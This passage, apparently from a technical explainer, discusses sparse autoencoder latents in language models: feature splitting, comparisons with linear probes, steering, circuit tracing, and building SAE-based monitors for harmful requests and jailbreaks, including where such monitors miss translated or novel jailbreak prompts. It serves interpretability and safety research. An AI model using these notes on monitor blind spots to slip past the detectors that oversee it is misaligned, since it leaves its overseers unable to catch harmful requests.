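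The monitor's accuracy depends on how it weights the latents. Suppose the engineer instead raised an alarm whenever any of 20 latents was active. If each were active on 0.5 per cent of harmless requests, independently of the others, the monitor would flag 9.5 per cent of harmless requests. Learning good weights requires labelled examples that cover the narrow cases. If none of the examples involves malware, they provide no basis for giving the malware latent any weight.

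### SAE latents against ordinary probes

An engineer with labelled examples could also skip the SAE and train an ordinary probe on the model's activations. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared the two approaches on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a sentence is grammatical or a headline made the front page. For each task, they trained a probe on the 16 or 128 SAE latents in Gemma 2 9B whose average activity differed most between the two classes. They compared it with five standard methods applied to the raw activations.

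To keep the comparison fair, the researchers chose the best method for each task on validation data and measured its AUROC on separate test data, both with and without SAE probes among the candidates. Under normal conditions, they chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and including SAE probes slightly lowered the average AUROC. They expected latents to help more when examples were scarce, one class was rare or many labels were wrong, but found no meaningful improvement in any of these conditions.

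On eight tasks, the researchers tested the probes on data that differed from the training data, and logistic regression on the raw activations generally did better than the SAE probe. One task was to recognise the phrase "living room". A latent described as responding to mentions of living rooms scored 0.99 in English but only 0.64 after the text was translated into French. The latent wasn't active on the French phrase at all, though its description didn't mention that it was specific to English.

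An earlier test at Anthropic slightly favoured SAE latents, but Kantamneni and colleagues suspected that its baseline was too weak. When they used each latent's highest value anywhere in the text, instead of its value on the last token, the SAE probes' win rate rose from 2.2 to 19.6 per cent. It fell to 8.7 per cent when they added to the comparison an ordinary probe that could also use the whole text.

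Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) studied how to detect harmful requests. They trained on about 4,000 prompts, some of which contained jailbreaks, wording designed to make a model comply with requests it would normally refuse. They tested on 3,850 prompts from other datasets, with jailbreaks that weren't in the training data. Some test prompts only looked harmful, for example because they asked for synonyms of the key words in a harmful request.

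| Detector | Prompts like the training data | Shifted prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on activations | 1.0 | 0.999 |
| Best single latent | Much worse | Worse, though close in some cases |
| About 20 latents | Nearly perfect | Clearly worse than the linear probe |
| Linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction | 0.002 below the linear probe | 0.048 below the linear probe |

We would expect the improvement from one latent to 20 if the SAE had divided harmful intent among many latents. But splitting can't explain the last row. A linear probe on the reconstruction computes the weighted sum given above, plus a constant, and it can use every latent, so its score doesn't depend on how the SAE divides the concept. The probe's lower score on shifted prompts suggests that the reconstruction left out information that the activations contained.

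Smith and colleagues also suggest that harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few of the model's concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE might not isolate it. Training the SAE further on chat data closed about half the gap to the linear probe. Partly because of these results, the team gave fundamental SAE research a lower priority.

Kantamneni and colleagues tested eight SAE designs on Gemma 2 2B, including the Matryoshka SAE, which greatly reduces absorption on the first-letter task. Newer designs did slightly better, but the trend wasn't statistically significant.

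### Steering one part of a concept

Steering means changing a model's behaviour by raising or lowering a latent's value. If the SAE has split the concept, changing one latent affects only part of it. In the earlier example, each of the five merged punctuation latents points halfway between punctuation in general and one particular mark. Amplifying the comma latent pushes the model towards commas as much as towards punctuation in general. Setting it to zero removes the punctuation direction on commas but leaves it on the other four marks.

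Amplifying all the parts equally works better, because the shared direction adds up while the specific ones point in different directions. With n such latents, the cosine similarity between their sum and the general direction is

similarity = √(n / (n + 1))

It is 0.71 for one latent and 0.91 for all five. Removal is harder, because setting all five latents to zero removes both the general information that punctuation is present and the specific information about which mark it is. To keep the specific information, an engineer has to know the shared direction and subtract only that.

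In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025) measured how well SAE latents control GPT-2 small on the task mentioned earlier, in which the model must work out who is receiving something. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", the model should continue with "Mary". They built a reference dictionary from three labelled attributes (the recipient's name, the giver's name, and which name comes first). The vector for each value of an attribute was the average activation on sentences with that value, minus the overall average.

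To change Mary to another name, they subtracted Mary's vector and added the other name's. With an SAE, they removed one latent and added another. An edit succeeded if the model predicted the same next token as it did with the activation from a sentence containing the new name. They also measured how much of the activation each edit replaced, because otherwise an SAE with one latent for every combination of the three attributes would score very well, even though swapping its latents would replace the whole activation.

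Ordinary SAEs with an L1 penalty did markedly worse than the reference dictionary, even though they were trained on the task's own sentences. TopK SAEs came close to the reference dictionary, and did best when the researchers chose the latents that brought the activation nearest to its target, whether or not their labels matched.

The researchers also found an extreme case of splitting. Their SAEs often used ten or more latents to represent which name comes first, although this has only two possible values. Each latent was active on a small, mostly separate group of sentences that shared a value, and the groups had no clear meaning. Suppose ten latents each cover a different tenth of the sentences with one value and no other sentences. Each has an F1 score of only 0.18, so someone who keeps only latents that score above 0.8 would discard all ten, even though together they cover every sentence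 with that value.

The latents were more alike across seeds and training sets than chance would predict, so this splitting wasn't just noise. The researchers reproduced the splitting with artificial data made from two overlapping clusters. Even with unlimited data, an SAE with many latents reached a lower loss than the ideal SAE, which had one latent per cluster.

Results on other tasks varied. For sentences about an event that began in a given year, swapping two latents to change the year gave the intended prediction 90 per cent of the time, compared with 38 per cent without an edit. Those SAEs were trained on the task's own sentences. In another test, with TopK SAEs trained on general children's stories, swapping as many as eight latents didn't match the full effect of the reference dictionary. The training text may not explain the difference in results, because the tasks and models also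 differed.

Outside this kind of controlled task, simpler methods have often done better. Farrell and colleagues tried to remove knowledge of biological weapons by fixing the values of related latents, but this worked less well than existing methods (cited by Kantamneni and colleagues). Wu and colleagues got similarly negative results on steering (cited by Smith and colleagues). Splitting might contribute to these failures, but neither comparison isolates its effect.

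### One cause spread over many nodes

Researchers use circuit analysis to try to explain how a model arrives at a particular output. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) replaced part of each layer with a cross-layer transcoder, which learns sparse features at each layer that can also contribute to later layers. They then drew a graph for each prompt. Its nodes include the active features, and its edges show how much each feature directly contributes to another or to the output.

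In one example, an 18-layer model was given the first letter, N, of the acronym for "The National Digital Analytics Group" and completed it with "DAG". Three features were active on "Digital", each responding to the word in different contexts or with different capitalisation. For this prompt, only the word's first letter, D, matters, and all three features contributed to the same later nodes, so the researchers grouped them into one "supernode". When they reversed the sign of the group's activations, the features that push the model to write "DA" became weaker, as expected from the graph.

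Without grouping, a concept split across several nodes can look less important than it is. If a concept accounts for 30 per cent of the influence on an output but ten nodes share it equally, each contributes 3 per cent, and a single node that contributes 5 per cent would rank above all ten. Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so researchers have to simplify these graphs before reading them, and how they rank nodes can affect the explanation they find.

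Splitting is a bigger problem when researchers compare prompts. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature active on all of them. They found none, and features appeared to become less general as the transcoder grew. Two prompts might therefore have no "during" feature in common even if the model completes both in the same way. A smaller transcoder may have more general features, but it captures less of the model's computation.

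The researchers grouped nodes by hand, choosing groups to suit the claim they were testing. They tried grouping automatically by the features' directions or by their connections in the graph, but neither method produced all the groups they needed. Hand grouping is slow and probably loses information. *Automated Circuit Interpretation via Probe Prompting*, a LessWrong post, quotes an estimate of about two hours per prompt for an experienced researcher.

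Language models can now do much of this work. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) asks a model to group features using written descriptions of them. For 97 of 100 questions about capitals that require an intermediate step, the model produced a group for that step. By automated measures, its groups were as easy to interpret as those made by people.

The method depends on accurate descriptions, but these can be badly wrong. Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent that identified places in Italy with an AUROC of 0.989, but its automatic description was "names of researchers and scientific authors". A model that relied on this description would put the latent in the wrong group. Researchers can check a group by changing all its features together and testing whether later nodes respond as expected.

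### When each part gets a fraction of the score

Splitting could also distort measurements that examine one latent at a time. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) calculated from the weights how strongly each latent would direct the next layer's attention towards other latents. They called a latent a query specialist if, in at least one attention head, its top ten targets received more than 95 per cent of its attention. About 54 per cent of latents were query specialists in Gemma 2 9B, compared with 10 per cent in Llama-3.1-8B.

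They suggest that splitting may be part of the reason, since the Llama dictionary had 32,768 latents and the Gemma dictionary 16,384. Suppose one latent has a direction x that gives it a score s with some target. If a larger dictionary divides x into two parts, αx and (1 − α)x, the scores become

αs and (1 − α)s

The effect on attention can be much larger than the effect on the score, because attention depends on the exponential of the score. Suppose one target scores 13 and the other 16,383 latents score 0. The target receives

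e¹³ / (e¹³ + 16,383)

or about 96 per cent of the attention, so the latent counts as a specialist. If a split halves the score to 6.5, the target's share falls to about 4 per cent.

Liu and Deng didn't test this possible explanation, and their method makes it less plausible. The derivation ignores normalisation, but they rescale each latent's direction before scoring it. If the parts differ from x only in length, as in the derivation, rescaling removes the difference and both parts get the full score. Splitting would lower the measured score only if the parts also differed from x in direction. If the overlap were 0.71, as in the punctuation example, and the rest of the direction contributed nothing, the score would fall from 13 to 9.2 and the target's share would fall to about 37 per cent.

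A larger dictionary can also lower the number of specialists without any splitting. In the same example, 32,767 competitors instead of 16,383 would reduce the target's share from 96 to 93 per cent, just below the cutoff. Liu and Deng acknowledge that the larger dictionary makes the competition harder, and the two models differ in other ways. A better test would compare dictionaries of different sizes for the same model, with the same number of competitors.

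### Narrow questions and new hypotheses

Splitting can be useful for narrow questions. Chanin and colleagues note that separate latents for upper-case and lower-case L may suit some purposes better than one latent for both. Likewise, an engineer who cares only about malware would prefer a malware latent to a general one for harmful requests, if the malware latent covers malware well.

Kantamneni and colleagues found a single latent that did better than larger probes on part of a well-known collection of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. The latent seemed to respond to ungrammatical text, and many of the sentences where its output differed from the label really were ungrammatical. A vote among three language models on 1,000 sentences differed from 25 per cent of the labels. On those sentences, the single latent was more accurate than a probe using 128 latents, which was considerably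 more accurate than an ordinary probe, although all three were about equally accurate on the sentences as a whole. A detector with fewer adjustable weights may have been less able to learn the labelling mistakes.

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* that most negative results for SAEs concern concepts researchers chose in advance. They accept that SAEs may be less effective for acting on known concepts, but consider them especially powerful for discovering unknown ones. Training an ordinary probe requires naming a concept and labelling examples of it, whereas an SAE can find patterns nobody thought to look for.

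Smith and colleagues found that one of the latents that best separated harmful from harmless prompts in their data appeared to respond to question marks. Only the harmless set contained questions, so a probe could have succeeded by learning punctuation. They corrected this and other formatting differences before comparing the methods, which probably helped the linear probe on shifted prompts. Kantamneni and colleagues similarly found that a latent for punctuation scored 0.82 on a collection of human and AI-written texts, because the AI texts more often ended in a full stop.

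Discovery of this kind doesn't need a unique set of features. If two dictionaries lead to different hypotheses, a researcher can test both against the data, and a fragment of a broader concept may be enough to reveal the problem. Kantamneni and colleagues also found the same punctuation problem without an SAE, by running an ordinary probe over 2.8 million tokens of other text and looking at where it was most active. They still saw a practical advantage in SAEs because tools for describing latents automatically already exist. In theory, SAEs can also pick out many separate patterns, whereas an ordinary probe can identify only the most relevant one.

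### Choosing and checking a dictionary

Reconstruction quality is a poor basis for choosing a dictionary. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested four SAE designs on artificial data with known features. Three recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the true features, although they explained about 71 per cent of the variance. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* (Kantamneni and Engels) also warns that reconstruction loss may not predict usefulness on practical tasks.

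It is better to compare several dictionary sizes on the task itself. When Kantamneni and colleagues tested probes built on groups of latents, dictionary size made relatively little difference, while using SAEs with a higher L0 or using more latents gave better probes. Size is likely to matter more when using a single latent, since a concept with its own latent in one dictionary may be divided among several in another.

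The test examples need labels for the concept's subtypes as well as the concept itself, so that a gap like the malware one is visible. There also need to be enough examples. Suppose a detector misses a subtype that makes up 2 per cent of harmful requests. A random sample of 50 harmful requests has a 36 per cent chance of containing none of that subtype. With 200 requests, the chance falls below 2 per cent. Deliberately collecting examples of each subtype is more efficient than random sampling.

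When a detector misses a case, the engineer can look at which other latents are active on it and add the relevant ones to the group. For steering or circuit analysis, the engineer should change the whole group at once and check that this has a larger effect than changing an equally active group of unrelated latents. For detection, an ordinary probe trained on the same examples provides a baseline. If the probe does better and nobody needs to interpret the individual latents, there is little reason to use the SAE as the detector.

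Repeating the process with SAEs trained from other seeds shows whether the result depends on one training run. The monitor can be reliable even if the individual latents differ, since many don't recur between runs. But the group from each run should perform similarly, including which cases it catches and what happens when the engineer removes it. If the groups catch different requests, using both may improve recall.

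Finally, the engineer should repeat the tests on harder inputs and unfamiliar subjects, without retraining the detector. For a monitor, these could include translated requests, new jailbreaks, longer conversations and harmless prompts that mention dangerous topics. The engineer should test probes the same way, because truth probes that worked on simple statements often failed on longer lists. If performance drops, training a new probe on the difficult inputs helps locate the problem. If the new probe works on the activations but not on the SAE's reconstruction, the SAE has lost the information, and adding more of its latents to the group won't recover it.
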